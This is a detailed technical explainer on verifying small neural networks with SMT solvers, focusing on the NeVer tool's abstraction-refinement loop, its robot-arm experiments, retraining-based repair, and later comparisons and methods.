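To reduce this part, the user has to lower the solver's minimum width for splitting, which lengthens the search. Lowering p does not help.

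### Why not give HySAT the sigmoid itself?

HySAT accepts the exponential function directly. Its successor, iSAT, has no division, so Grundt and colleagues rewrote z = σ(x) as the equivalent equation 1 = z · (1 + exp(−x)). Pulina and Tacchella could have used this encoding instead of boxes.

Undecidability, one of their two reasons for abstracting, matters little for HySAT. Because of it, HySAT must sometimes return a candidate box instead of a definite answer, but it can do that for linear constraints too, as the example with y = x shows. The boxes would help more with a solver that handles linear arithmetic exactly, which could then always reach a definite answer about the boxed network. Their other reason is the amount of computation, which has to be measured, and the 2010 paper reports no run of HySAT on the network with its exponentials in place.

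Scheibler and colleagues tried the direct approach in 2015 with iSAT3, the third implementation of the algorithm after HySAT and iSAT. Their network, a controller that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, had two hidden layers and four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives its size as 26 nodes. The task was harder than NeVer's because the solver had to analyze the controller and the physics together over successive 20-millisecond steps.

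With the network and the physics written out as ordinary constraints, iSAT3 checked a simple property over one step in 2 seconds, two steps in 95 seconds and three steps in 660 seconds. It did not finish four steps within the 900-second limit. Scheibler and colleagues attributed the slow performance to the discarded small improvements and to the order in which the solver processed its constraints, which made it calculate the same bounds repeatedly.

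They then built the whole network and the physics into the solver as five new functions, which hid all the intermediate values from the search. Checking the simple property over 500 steps, or ten seconds of simulated time, now took 75 seconds. This required 1,024-bit numbers, because outward rounding widens the intervals with every operation. A more demanding property, which required calculating from outputs back to inputs, took less than 2 seconds over ten steps, the longest run they reported for it. They still concluded that they could verify only very basic safety properties over short time horizons. The experiment does not show how much the sigmoids alone slowed the search, because the new functions replaced the network and the physics at once, and the physics alone had contributed over 400 constraints.

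Grundt and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2022. They trained 16 networks with 24 to 500 hidden neurons to advise a train when to brake, and gave iSAT four questions about each, with a limit of four hours per run. They encoded the sigmoid in three ways:

| Encoding of the sigmoid | Runs finished, of 64 | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes of width 0.5 | 26 | 2.67 hours |
| Formula with the exponential | 32 | 2.15 hours |
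| New sigmoid operation built into iSAT | 36 | 1.83 hours |

The averages understate the real times because they count an unfinished run as four hours. The box encoding was much faster in some runs, but in one of the four scenarios iSAT proved the property for two networks with each of the other encodings and for none with the boxes. These boxes were tighter than NeVer's because their limits were the values of σ at both ends of each step.

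Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many implications make the Boolean search harder, but they did not test this. The two-neuron example fits their explanation. With a built-in sigmoid operation, a solver can deduce x > −0.201 directly from s₁ > 0.45, and x < 0.201 from s₂ < 0.55. Calculating forwards again gives s₁ < 0.55 and s₂ > 0.45, so v < 0.1. This contradicts v > 0.45, and the solver needs no split to show it. With the boxes, HySAT had to split the interval first, because no implication applies until the input is confined to one step.

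The comparison covers networks at least eight times as large as the robot network, with boxes of fixed width. NeVer starts with coarse boxes and refines them only when necessary, so the result does not show which encoding would have been faster for three neurons in 2010. It is still evidence against the assumption that removing the exponential makes the problem easier for this type of solver.

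## What happens when the solver returns a counterexample?

When HySAT returns a box, NeVer runs the concrete network on one input from it to check whether the counterexample is real. If the output violates the bounds, NeVer stops. Otherwise, it refines the abstraction and calls HySAT again.

### The loop step by step

Pulina and Tacchella call this procedure counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement (CETAR). The user chooses a starting value for the abstraction parameter p and the refinement rate r. NeVer then works as follows:

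1. Train the network ν on the examples.
2. Build the abstract network ν̃_p for the current p.
3. Give HySAT the abstract network, the input box and the negated safety bounds.
4. If HySAT answers "unsatisfiable", stop and report "safe".
5. Otherwise, compute the midpoint s of the returned box by taking the middle of each input's interval.
6. Compute ν(s) with the real sigmoids. If the result is below l or above h, stop and report "unsafe".
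7. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious. Divide p by r and go back to step 2.

After k refinements, p equals its starting value divided by r^k. At r = 1.1, halving the height of the boxes takes just over seven refinements. Refinement doesn't change the concrete network, but a variant of the loop also retrains the network on each spurious counterexample.

NeVer starts with coarse boxes because HySAT slows down sharply as p shrinks. In one check, starting with p at 0.05 instead of 0.5 made HySAT more than 200 times slower. A property that holds by a wide margin may need only one pass at the coarse setting.

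### How far to trust each verdict

An "unsafe" verdict depends on a single evaluation of the concrete network ν. HySAT only narrows the input intervals, so their midpoint s is always an allowed input. If ν(s) is outside the bounds, the property fails, even if HySAT returned only a candidate solution or the abstraction was faulty. The only remaining doubt is when ν(s) is so close to a bound that rounding could change the result.

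A "safe" verdict can be trusted only if the boxes enclose the curve, the formula describes the abstract network correctly, and HySAT has no relevant bugs. A programming error that placed some boxes too low could make NeVer report "safe" for an unsafe network, but never "unsafe" for a safe one.

A "spurious" verdict applies only to the midpoint of the box that HySAT returns. For example, if a network consists of one sigmoid with an upper safety bound of 0.625, and HySAT returns the box [0.50, 0.52], the midpoint gives σ(0.51) = 0.6248, which is just inside the bound. NeVer would treat the counterexample as spurious, even though every input above 0.5108, almost half of the box, violates the bound.

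Such a miss slows verification but does not lead to a false proof. Because the abstraction is consistent, an input that violates the bounds in the concrete network also violates them in the abstract network, for every value of p. HySAT therefore cannot correctly return "unsatisfiable" in any later pass.

A stronger test would have taken little computation. A box with six inputs has 64 corners, and evaluating a network with three hidden neurons at all of them takes a fraction of a second. In the example with one sigmoid, testing the upper end of the box would have found the violation. NeVer could also have started from the midpoint and moved in the direction that increases the output fastest.

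### Triggered, not guided

NeVer's loop is a simplified version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed for model checking in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Model checking automatically explores all the states a system can reach. Hardware has too many states to list, so engineers group states together and check the smaller model. The 2003 journal version, which Pulina and Tacchella cite, describes such abstraction as typically a manual process that requires considerable creativity. CEGAR automates it by working out why each false counterexample arose.

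Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and wraps around after 5, so that 4 is followed by 0. The property to verify is that it never reaches 5. A coarse model might put the values 0 to 4 in one group and 5 in another. Since 3 + 2 = 5, this model allows a move from the first group to the second, which is a counterexample. The real counter moves from 0 to 2, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose because the model groups 0 with 3, the only value in the first group from which the counter can move to 5.

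The refinement has to separate these two values. Splitting the group into {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3} does so and completes the proof, because adding 2 never takes the counter out of {0, 2, 4}. The model needed only one extra group, and analyzing the counterexample showed where to add it. In the conference version, also titled *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke and colleagues tested the approach on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so such a design has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

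When the solver returns a counterexample, NeVer divides p by r without analyzing the counterexample. This changes every box of every neuron by the same rule, whatever the counterexample was, which is why Pulina and Tacchella chose the word "triggered".

The earlier example of a network with output weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 shows how the two approaches differ. For one input, the abstract output at p = 0.5 reached 0.714, above a safety bound of 0.7, although the real output was 0.587. The excess of 0.127 has three parts:

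| Neuron | Real contribution | Highest abstract contribution | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.598 | 0.063 |
| 2 | −0.255 | −0.227 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.342 | 0.035 |

Half of the excess comes from the first neuron. A guided refinement could split only that neuron's step from 0.5 to 1.0 into two halves. This would lower the abstract output for this input to 0.664 and remove the counterexample, using 31 boxes instead of 30. NeVer instead reduces p to 0.4545 and rebuilds the whole abstraction. This lowers the abstract output to 0.678 and also removes the counterexample, but uses 36 boxes.

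The guided method often removes one counterexample but leaves others close by, and each one requires another call to the solver. A uniform refinement tightens most of the abstraction at once and takes one line of code, and the extra boxes it creates hardly matter for a network with three hidden neurons.

NeVer's rule also does not guarantee progress, because a smaller p can raise the upper limit for a particular input. The same spurious counterexample can therefore survive a refinement, and new ones can appear. Later methods use the counterexample to guide the refinement. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses it to choose which merged neuron to split, and *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds linear bounds that exclude the counterexample from the abstraction of an S-shaped function.

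### Does the loop always stop?

The loop repeats until it produces a proof or a real violation, with no limit on the number of passes. Whether it ends depends on how close the network's real output comes to the bounds.

If the real output always stays at least a margin δ inside both bounds, the abstract network is safe once its slack is no larger than δ. The number of refinements needed is at most the smallest whole number k for which

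k ≥ ln(p₀ · Σ_j |c_j| / (4δ)) / ln r

where p₀ is the starting value of p. For output weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, a margin of 0.05, p₀ = 0.5 and r = 1.1, this gives 16 refinements. Halving the margin to 0.025 raises the number to 24. NeVer may finish earlier, since the slack is a worst case.

This guarantee assumes a solver that decides the boxed formula exactly. The width of HySAT's candidate boxes adds slack, and if the margin is smaller than that slack, HySAT may return a candidate box in every pass, no matter how fine the abstraction becomes.

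If the output touches a bound without crossing it, the network is safe by definition, since the bounds themselves are allowed values. But at the input where it touches, the abstract output extends past the bound at practically every p. HySAT then keeps finding counterexamples that the concrete network never confirms, and the loop runs forever. An exact tie is improbable in practice, but a near tie is not, particularly when a user keeps tightening the bounds to find the narrowest provable range.

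The algorithm may also fail to terminate when the network is unsafe. HySAT may return any input for which the abstract output crosses a bound, and for some of these inputs the network's real output is just inside the bound. Nothing in the algorithm prevents HySAT from choosing one of these spurious inputs every time. As p shrinks, their real outputs move closer to the bound, while the region of real violations stays the same size. Finding a real violation therefore usually becomes more likely with each pass, but never certain.

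A third verdict would have solved most of this. With an exact solver, the network's real output on any spurious counterexample is within one slack of a bound. Once the slack falls below, say, one millimetre, NeVer could stop and report that the network's output comes within a millimetre of the bound or crosses it. An engineer would often find that as useful as a definite answer.

Writers disagree about whether NeVer is complete, meaning that it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Pulina and Tacchella call their procedure "a complete abstraction-refinement algorithm", but they may only mean that it is a whole algorithm, because they write elsewhere that they hope to reach an answer within a reasonable number of refinements. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné class NeVer as a complete method, which they define as one that can report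 precisely whether a property holds. Lindsey Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, calls the approximation sound but not complete.

Kuper's description is correct for a single abstraction, which can reject a safe network at any fixed p. Refinement solves this problem for safe networks with a sufficient margin, but not for those whose outputs touch a bound, and it does not guarantee that NeVer finds every real violation. The whole loop is therefore also incomplete, and Urban and Miné's classification is too generous.

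### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested the loop on their network for the PUMA 500 arm. The network predicts a position relative to the centre of the robot's workspace. They generated the training examples by simulating the arm with ROBOOP, a free robotics library. Training for 500 passes through the data took 0.64 seconds.

They set p to 0.5 and r to 1.1 and began with the bounds they wanted, ±0.35 metres. Whenever NeVer found a violation, they widened the bounds. Once it reported "safe", they narrowed them again to find the tightest range they could prove. The table gives their results, with p and the number of boxes per neuron in the last pass calculated from their settings:

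| Bounds (m) | Verdict | Passes | Last p | Boxes per neuron | Total time (s) | HySAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 0.257 | 24 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 0.233 | 26 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 0.175 | 38 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 0.193 | 34 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

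NeVer proved that the prediction always stays within ±0.575 metres. It also found an input that pushes the prediction beyond ±0.55 metres, so the largest deviation from zero is between 0.55 and 0.575 metres. Random sampling could have found such an input, but it could not have proved the upper bound.

This conclusion assumes that all six rows concern the same network. NeVer spent at least 0.67 seconds outside HySAT in every row, slightly more than the training time, so it apparently retrained the network for each one. The rows are comparable only if each training run produced the same weights. The verdicts are consistent with identical weights, since no bounds wider than a safe pair were found unsafe.

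The slowest runs were closest to the network's real limit. Real violations are rarer at ±0.55 than at ±0.35, so HySAT returned spurious inputs for longer before one midpoint was a real violation. At ±0.575, the network is safe by less than 0.025 metres, and NeVer needed ten refinements to prove this.

At ±0.6, a single pass was enough, so even the coarsest abstraction overestimated the network's largest deviation by less than 0.05 metres. A likely reason is that the output is most extreme where the neurons are saturated. The sigmoid is close to 0 or 1 there, while the bottom box starts at exactly 0 and the top box ends at exactly 1. The boxes are much less accurate in the middle of the curve, where the output is less likely to reach its extremes.

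The refinement rate of 1.1 made NeVer repeat a lot of work, because every pass gave HySAT a new formula. A rate of 2 would have taken p from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125, and would probably have proved the ±0.575 bounds in three passes. The last formula would have had 58 boxes per neuron instead of 34, so whether this was faster would depend on how much the extra boxes slowed HySAT down.

### Why an accurate network had such wide bounds

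The proven range of ±0.575 metres is 64 per cent wider than the ±0.35 metres that Pulina and Tacchella wanted, and they concede that this range would not be very satisfactory in a practical application. But the network's root mean squared error was only 0.024 metres.

The first spurious counterexample from the ±0.575 run helps explain the contrast. At that input, the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17 metres. The error of 0.314 metres was 13 times the root mean squared error and more than twice the largest error in the leave-one-out test. NeVer classified the counterexample as spurious because 0.484 is inside ±0.575, but the prediction violated the bounds that Pulina and Tacchella wanted.

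The leave-one-out test could not have revealed this error. It measures how well the network predicts examples that resemble the rest of the data, and 141 examples cover very little of a six-dimensional box. A regular grid with only three values per joint has 729 points. In addition, 74 per cent of the box's volume lies within a tenth of a side length of some face, where there may be few examples. HySAT searches the whole box for the worst input, including the parts that the examples miss.

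Training did not discourage such outputs either, because it adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples without using the safety bounds. All 141 positions were within ±0.35 metres, but nothing forced a network fitted to them to stay in that range on other inputs.

### What the experiment leaves open

The wide bounds may partly reflect how far the real arm moves. The property covers every combination of joint angles in the input box, but Pulina and Tacchella neither give the limits of that box nor show that the real arm stays within ±0.35 metres throughout it. If some allowed combination moves the real arm to 0.5 metres, a network that predicts that position correctly would be classed as unsafe.

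The arm's real position could plausibly exceed 0.35 metres at the violating inputs. The PUMA 560, the best-known arm of the series, has two main links of about 0.43 metres each, so it can easily reach beyond 0.35 metres along an axis if its joints move freely. The simulator could have settled this by calculating the real position at each violating input. Pulina and Tacchella report this comparison for the spurious counterexample at 0.484 metres, where the network was clearly wrong, but not for the violations behind the three "unsafe" verdicts.

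Kuper raises a different objection, that nobody needs a neural network for this task. The position of the end of the arm can be calculated from the joint angles and link lengths by adding vectors. Pulina and Tacchella chose such a task because the simulator gave them the right answer for any input, which they needed to judge the network's errors. They acknowledge that networks are useful precisely where the function is unknown. Kuper notes that their follow-up paper uses a harder problem, in which the network predicts the forces and torques inside a robot arm from the positions and velocities of its joints.

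Kuper also points out that an engineer who needs the output to stay in a range can clamp it, replacing values above 0.35 with 0.35 and values below −0.35 with −0.35. This guarantees the property without a verifier, but it does not make the prediction correct. For the input at which the network predicted 0.484 metres, the clamped output would still be 0.18 metres from the true position, and the engineer would no longer see that anything was wrong. For a property this simple, the inputs that NeVer found were arguably more useful than its proof, because they showed where the network's predictions could not be trusted.

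## Does retraining on spurious counterexamples make a network safer?

A spurious counterexample does not show that the concrete network is unsafe, but Pulina and Tacchella thought it could still help to improve the network. It is an input at which the network would violate the bounds if its response were a little less precise. They call such an input a "weak spot" of the abstract network and suspected that the concrete network is often weak there too. They therefore added spurious counterexamples to the training examples and retrained the network, which they call repair.

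Retraining on spurious counterexamples may make a network safer, because the network's real output at such a point lies at most about one slack from a bound. If the bounds are much wider than the range of the training data, that output is probably more extreme than any in the data, which suggests that the network is extrapolating badly. This happened at the first spurious counterexample for the bounds of ±0.575 metres, where the network's prediction of 0.484 metres was far too high. The argument is weaker when the bounds are close to the range of the data, because an output just inside them may be correct.

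A new training example needs a label, the output that the network should learn for that input. Manual repair uses the simulator's answer as the label, while automated repair uses the network's own output, so it also works when nobody can calculate the right answer.

### Manual repair

Pulina and Tacchella took the first spurious counterexample from the ±0.575 check, labelled it with the simulator's output of 0.17 metres, added it to the original 141 training examples and trained a new network on all 142. They also drew ten random inputs from the input box, labelled each with the simulator and trained ten control networks, each on the original 141 examples plus one random input. NeVer then searched for the tightest bounds it could prove for each network.

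They then repeated this with a second spurious counterexample and ten new controls, starting from the 142 examples in every case.

| Training examples | Bounds with a spurious counterexample added (m) | Bounds of the ten random controls (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 141 | ±0.575 (nothing added) | |
| One more | ±0.40 | ±0.47 to ±0.60 |
| Two more | ±0.355 | ±0.40 to ±0.56 |

Two added examples were enough to bring the provable range almost down to the ±0.35 metres that Pulina and Tacchella wanted.

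A rough calculation makes it plausible that one example in 142 can matter so much. Training of this kind usually minimises the sum of the squared errors. The network's error at the first counterexample was 0.314 metres, or 0.099 when squared. With a root mean squared error of 0.024 metres, all 141 original examples together contribute only about 0.081, so the new example outweighed them all until the network learned to fit it. A random input with a typical error of 0.024 metres would contribute about 170 times less than the counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella also found that the network's outputs at the random inputs were, on average, within the range they wanted, so there was little error to correct at those inputs.

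### What the random controls establish

If training on a spurious counterexample were no better than training on a random input, each of the 11 networks in a round would be equally likely to have the tightest bounds. The network trained on the counterexample would have a 1/11 chance of coming first in one round and a 1/121 chance, or about 0.8 per cent, of coming first in both, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

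The controls show only that the counterexamples worked better than uniformly random inputs. Pulina and Tacchella did not compare them with inputs chosen by a simpler method. For instance, they could have evaluated the network at 10,000 random inputs, which takes a fraction of a second, and added the one with the most extreme output to the training set. If that had worked equally well, the solver would not have been needed for repair.

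The controls also show how much the result depends on chance. In the first round, at least one control ended with wider bounds than the original network, although it had been trained on an additional correct example. In the second round, none of the ten controls improved on the ±0.40 that NeVer had proved before the random input was added, and at least one widened to ±0.56. A small change to the data can therefore move the bounds by more than 0.1 metres in either direction. Pulina and Tacchella trained only one network on each counterexample, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if they retrained with different starting weights.

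All of these networks learned the same function from nearly the same data, and the original network was tiny. In such a small network, correcting one point shifts the output over much of the input box. A larger network might learn the new example without changing its behaviour elsewhere, so one counterexample might narrow its bounds much less. Pulina and Tacchella do not report the prediction error of the repaired networks, so the narrower bounds may have come with worse predictions on other inputs. They concede that a precise theoretical explanation of the effect "remains to be found".

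### Automated repair

Automated repair changes what NeVer does after it finds that a counterexample is spurious. NeVer adds the midpoint s of the returned box to the training examples, labelled with the network's output ν(s), which it has already calculated. It then refines p as usual and trains a new network on the enlarged set for the next pass.

A "safe" verdict is as reliable as before, because it always concerns the network that NeVer trained last. Pulina and Tacchella ran the loop with four pairs of bounds. The last column, calculated from their times, is the part of the total that neither training nor HySAT explains:

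| Bounds (m) | Verdict | Passes | Total time (s) | Training (s) | HySAT (s) | Unexplained (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 11 | 9.50 | 7.31 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| ±0.400 | unsafe | 7 | 6.74 | 4.68 | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| ±0.425 | unsafe | 13 | 24.93 | 8.74 | 1.52 | 14.67 |
| ±0.450 | safe | 3 | 3.11 | 1.92 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The times in the ±0.425 row do not add up, though this does not affect the verdict. The training time is probably correct, since it comes to about 0.67 seconds per pass, as in the other rows. If the HySAT time has a misplaced decimal point and should be 15.2 seconds instead of 1.52, only about one second remains unexplained.

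NeVer needed three passes, and therefore two self-labelled examples, to obtain a network that it could prove safe at ±0.45 metres. These bounds are 0.125 metres tighter than those without repair, but 0.095 metres wider than those Pulina and Tacchella reached with two examples labelled by the simulator.

Without repair, the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts applied to the same network and together located its limit. With repair, each run retrained its own network, so the verdicts apply to different networks. The network that NeVer proved safe at ±0.45 might also be safe at ±0.425, because the violation at ±0.425 came from another network, trained on up to 12 additional examples.

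### Why would a network learn from its own answers?

NeVer labels a spurious counterexample s with the network's own output and trains a new network with s among its examples. The new network is trained to reproduce the old network's output at s, which lies within the safety bounds because the counterexample is spurious. This discourages the new network from leaving the bounds near s, where the original examples may be sparse. The example would have no effect if NeVer continued training the old network from its current weights, because that network's error at s is already zero.

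Pulina and Tacchella instead justify the label by arguing that the network should accurately approximate the true function. That is reasonable for a typical input, but the loop selects inputs where the output is unusually close to a bound. At the one spurious counterexample for which they report both the network's output and the true value, the network was wrong by 0.314 metres. Self-labelling would have trained the next network to predict the same 0.484 metres there. Automated repair can therefore narrow the output range while preserving errors within it.

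Part of the improvement may also come from training several networks. The provable bounds of the random controls varied widely, and the loop stops as soon as one network passes the check. It also stops if it finds a real violation, so repeated training does not always help. Measuring the value of the self-labelled counterexamples would require a control retrained on self-labelled random inputs, but Pulina and Tacchella ran random controls only for manual repair.

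NeVer also proved a network safe at ±0.45 using repair without refinement, with p fixed at 0.5. This took 36 passes, 12 times as many as with refinement, and each pass took about 1.6 times as long. The total time was 59.12 seconds, about 19 times as long as with refinement.

By the last pass, the loop had added 35 examples, a quarter as many as in the original data, and all of them were predictions of earlier networks. Pulina and Tacchella warn that this creates a high risk of overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but predicts poorly elsewhere. The coarse abstraction adds to the problem because it can lead NeVer to reject and retrain a network that is already safe.

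### What retraining can undo

Pulina and Tacchella acknowledge that a network trained on one more example may lose bounds that NeVer could prove before. This happened to the controls that ended up with wider bounds. Training adjusts all the weights at once, so a correction in one part of the input box can push the output up in another. According to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), retraining does not always correct the intended defect, and existing studies had reduced the damage to previously correct behaviour but had not reported a repair that caused none.

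In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) measured how far such changes can spread in controllers that had to keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front. One group of repairs alternated between using a verifier to find failing regions and training further on those failures. To limit side effects, the training data also included safe behaviour of the original controller.

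Retraining produced controllers that the verifier could certify for both types the researchers tested. It changed 96.9 per cent of the controller's behaviour for one type and 47.8 per cent for the other, although the average change in the second case was small. The researchers' own method, which changes a controller's action only in selected small regions of its input space, changed 8.2 per cent and was much faster. They designed these comparisons to evaluate that method, which works only for controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of regions.

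Retraining also takes time. At ±0.35 metres, automated repair spent 77 per cent of its time on training, although the robot network trains in under a second. If a network took one day to train, the 13 passes of the ±0.425 run would take almost two weeks. Kuper therefore doubts that the repair loop would be practical for networks that train slowly, but considers the verification loop useful even for them. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on removing unwanted data from trained networks, adds that the outcome of retraining is partly random and that an organisation may not have the original training data if it got its network from someone else.

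### Learning from real violations instead

NeVer stops when it finds a real violation, so the network is never retrained on the inputs where it most needs correcting. Automated repair would have to be changed to use these inputs, because the network's own output at each one is outside the bounds and would be a harmful label. Later methods concentrate on real violations, so they need another source of correct labels. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) points out that obtaining these labels may require collecting more data.

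Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, avoid labels for the counterexamples by penalising the violation itself. For NeVer's property, their measure of how well an output y satisfies the bounds would be

f(y) = min(y − l, h − y)

This is negative exactly when y is outside the bounds. For example, with bounds of ±0.35, an output of 0.40 gives −0.05. Training minimises the usual error plus a penalty of μ · 0.05, where μ is a weight that starts at 1. If the output still violates the bounds after training, the method doubles μ and continues from the current weights. An optimisation algorithm searches for violations, and a verifier checks the network only when the search finds no more.

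The method was tested on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Of 36 attempted repairs, 28 succeeded, six ran out of time after three hours, and in two the verifier could not decide. The repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on a median of 99.5 per cent of test inputs. All 100 attempted repairs of a network that recognises handwritten digits also succeeded, but its accuracy fell from 97.8 per cent to a median of 96.0 per cent.

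The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled random inputs and labelled them with the original network's outputs. NeVer also labels inputs this way, but in their method the labels serve to preserve the network's behaviour, while the penalty corrects the violations.

The penalty is zero at a spurious counterexample because the network's output is within the bounds. Such a method therefore learns nothing from the inputs that Pulina and Tacchella considered most informative, unless it also penalises outputs that come too close to a bound.

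### Does a repair loop terminate?

If a network is safe with a sufficient margin and the solver is exact, refinement alone ends after a predictable number of passes. Automated repair loses this guarantee because each pass produces a new network, whose margin and output weights may differ. The guarantee would hold again if every network in the loop kept at least a fixed margin and its output weights stayed below a fixed limit, but the training doesn't ensure this.

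Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, examined the question for repair with real violations. They count the 2010 paper among the methods that enlarge the training set, together with adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to make it fail. They describe repair as an optimisation problem. If θ stands for all the weights and biases of the network and J(θ) measures how badly it performs its task, the aim is to

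minimise J(θ) subject to l ≤ ν_θ(x) ≤ h for every x in the input box

There are infinitely many conditions, one per input. The loop handles them by keeping a finite list of inputs. It finds the best θ that satisfies the conditions on the list, has a verifier look for a violation elsewhere, adds that input to the list and repeats. Whether this always ends depends on the model and on which violation the verifier returns:

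| Model and inputs | Violation returned | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded inputs | the worst | yes |
| Single sigmoid or ReLU neuron, input box | the worst, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | the worst | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | the worst | not always |
| Any of these, even a linear model | any | not always |

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.

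The positive results depend on the worst inputs being corners of the input box. A linear function reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, and so does a single sigmoid neuron, because its output always rises or always falls as each input increases. A box has finitely many corners and every pass adds a new one, so the loop must end. With more neurons, the worst input can be anywhere in the box. For example, σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) is largest at x = 0, the middle of [−2, 2], and training can move that point.

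Their example for arbitrary violations is a model that outputs θ − x for inputs between 0 and 1. The output must not be negative. Among the models that meet this condition, the best is the one with θ closest to zero, so the correct repair is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the loop finds this repair immediately. But the verifier may return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2. Each time, the loop raises θ just enough to satisfy the newest condition, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

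HySAT also returns the first solution it finds, and the examples NeVer adds are not violations. NeVer has no equivalent of the listed conditions, because training only reduces the total error and may leave the output at an added input outside the bounds. So none of the positive results applies to automated repair.

In experiments, arbitrary violations did much less harm than the theory allows. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of networks, including ACAS Xu and the digit classifier, using either a verifier that found the worst violation or one that stopped at the first. Repairing with the worst violations usually took fewer passes, but finding them took so long that stopping at the first was faster overall in most cases for these larger networks.

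Retraining loops with exact guarantees in theory can also fail because training is inexact. For 100 linear models from a database index, Boetius and colleagues replaced the loop with a direct calculation that finds a repair whenever one exists. Under the stricter of two error limits, the calculation repaired 72 per cent of the models and *SpecRepair* repaired 58 per cent, so the loop missed some possible repairs.

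*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) found that, without a good starting network, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. The robot network's low average error may therefore have helped NeVer. Still, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that combining an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many problems.

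The closest recent parallel to retraining on spurious counterexamples is in control theory. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, trains a function that measures distances between a system's states, under which nearby trajectories provably move closer together. To verify a condition g(x) ≤ 0, the verifier checks the stricter condition g(x) ≤ −m on a grid of points, with the margin m covering the gaps between them. A grid point can fail this stricter test and still satisfy g(x) ≤ 0, but the loop uses it for retraining anyway.

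Preciado identifies a way for this loop to get stuck. If training only requires g(x) ≤ −ε, with ε smaller than m, a function can meet that requirement everywhere and still fail the verifier's test. The training error is then zero, so retraining leaves the function unchanged and the verifier rejects it again. NeVer with p fixed at 0.5 has a similar problem, since HySAT may reject a safe network until training happens to produce one with a large enough margin. Refinement reduces the margin that the proof requires, which probably explains why three passes were enough with refinement and 36 were needed without it.

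Preciado proves that the loop ends if the learner always finds a function that meets the verifier's margin at every point collected so far. Each rejection must then add a new grid point, and the grid is finite. But ordinary training does not guarantee such a learner, and the number of grid points can be enormous. Making the training margin larger than the verifier's removes the cause of the stall, but in Preciado's matched experiments it did not produce more successful proofs within the compute limit.

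## How did other SMT solvers cope with the same problems?

The boxed network contains only linear constraints, so many solvers besides HySAT can check it. In a 2011 comparison, Pulina and Tacchella found that such formulas were hard for the leading solvers, which limited the networks anyone could verify in practice.

### The comparisons of 2011 and 2012

The 2011 paper cites the solvers HySAT, MathSAT, Yices and CVC3. Unlike HySAT, the last three use exact fractions, so any point they return satisfies the boxed formula, though it may still be a spurious counterexample for the network.

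Pulina and Tacchella (2012) extended the test in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*. In the abstract they call MLP verification "an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers", although the yearly solver competition showed steady progress on other problems. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the 2012 work as an improved version of NeVer's algorithm. They say its developers compared it with a range of SMT solvers on several properties and network shapes. Leofante and colleagues say the early networks had tens of activation functions and concede that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks.

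Neither abstract gives running times or the number of problems each solver finished. Later authors usually summarize the comparisons as a limit of about 20 hidden neurons.

### Where the limit of 20 neurons comes from

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2019), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner cite the 2012 paper and write that SMT solvers do not scale "beyond toy examples (20 hidden neurons)" with monolithic encodings, in which a single formula describes the whole network.

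Two years earlier, in *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues wrote that deep networks are "experimentally beyond the reach" of general-purpose tools, including existing SMT solvers, but gave no numbers for these tools. They added that dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example "a single hidden layer with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes". They cited Pulina and Tacchella for both statements. Giacobbe and colleagues instead treat 20 neurons as the ceiling for SMT solvers in general.

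The figure must come from the follow-up work, since the 2010 robot network had three hidden neurons. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* lists the 2010 networks as having six nodes, which matches only the number of inputs.

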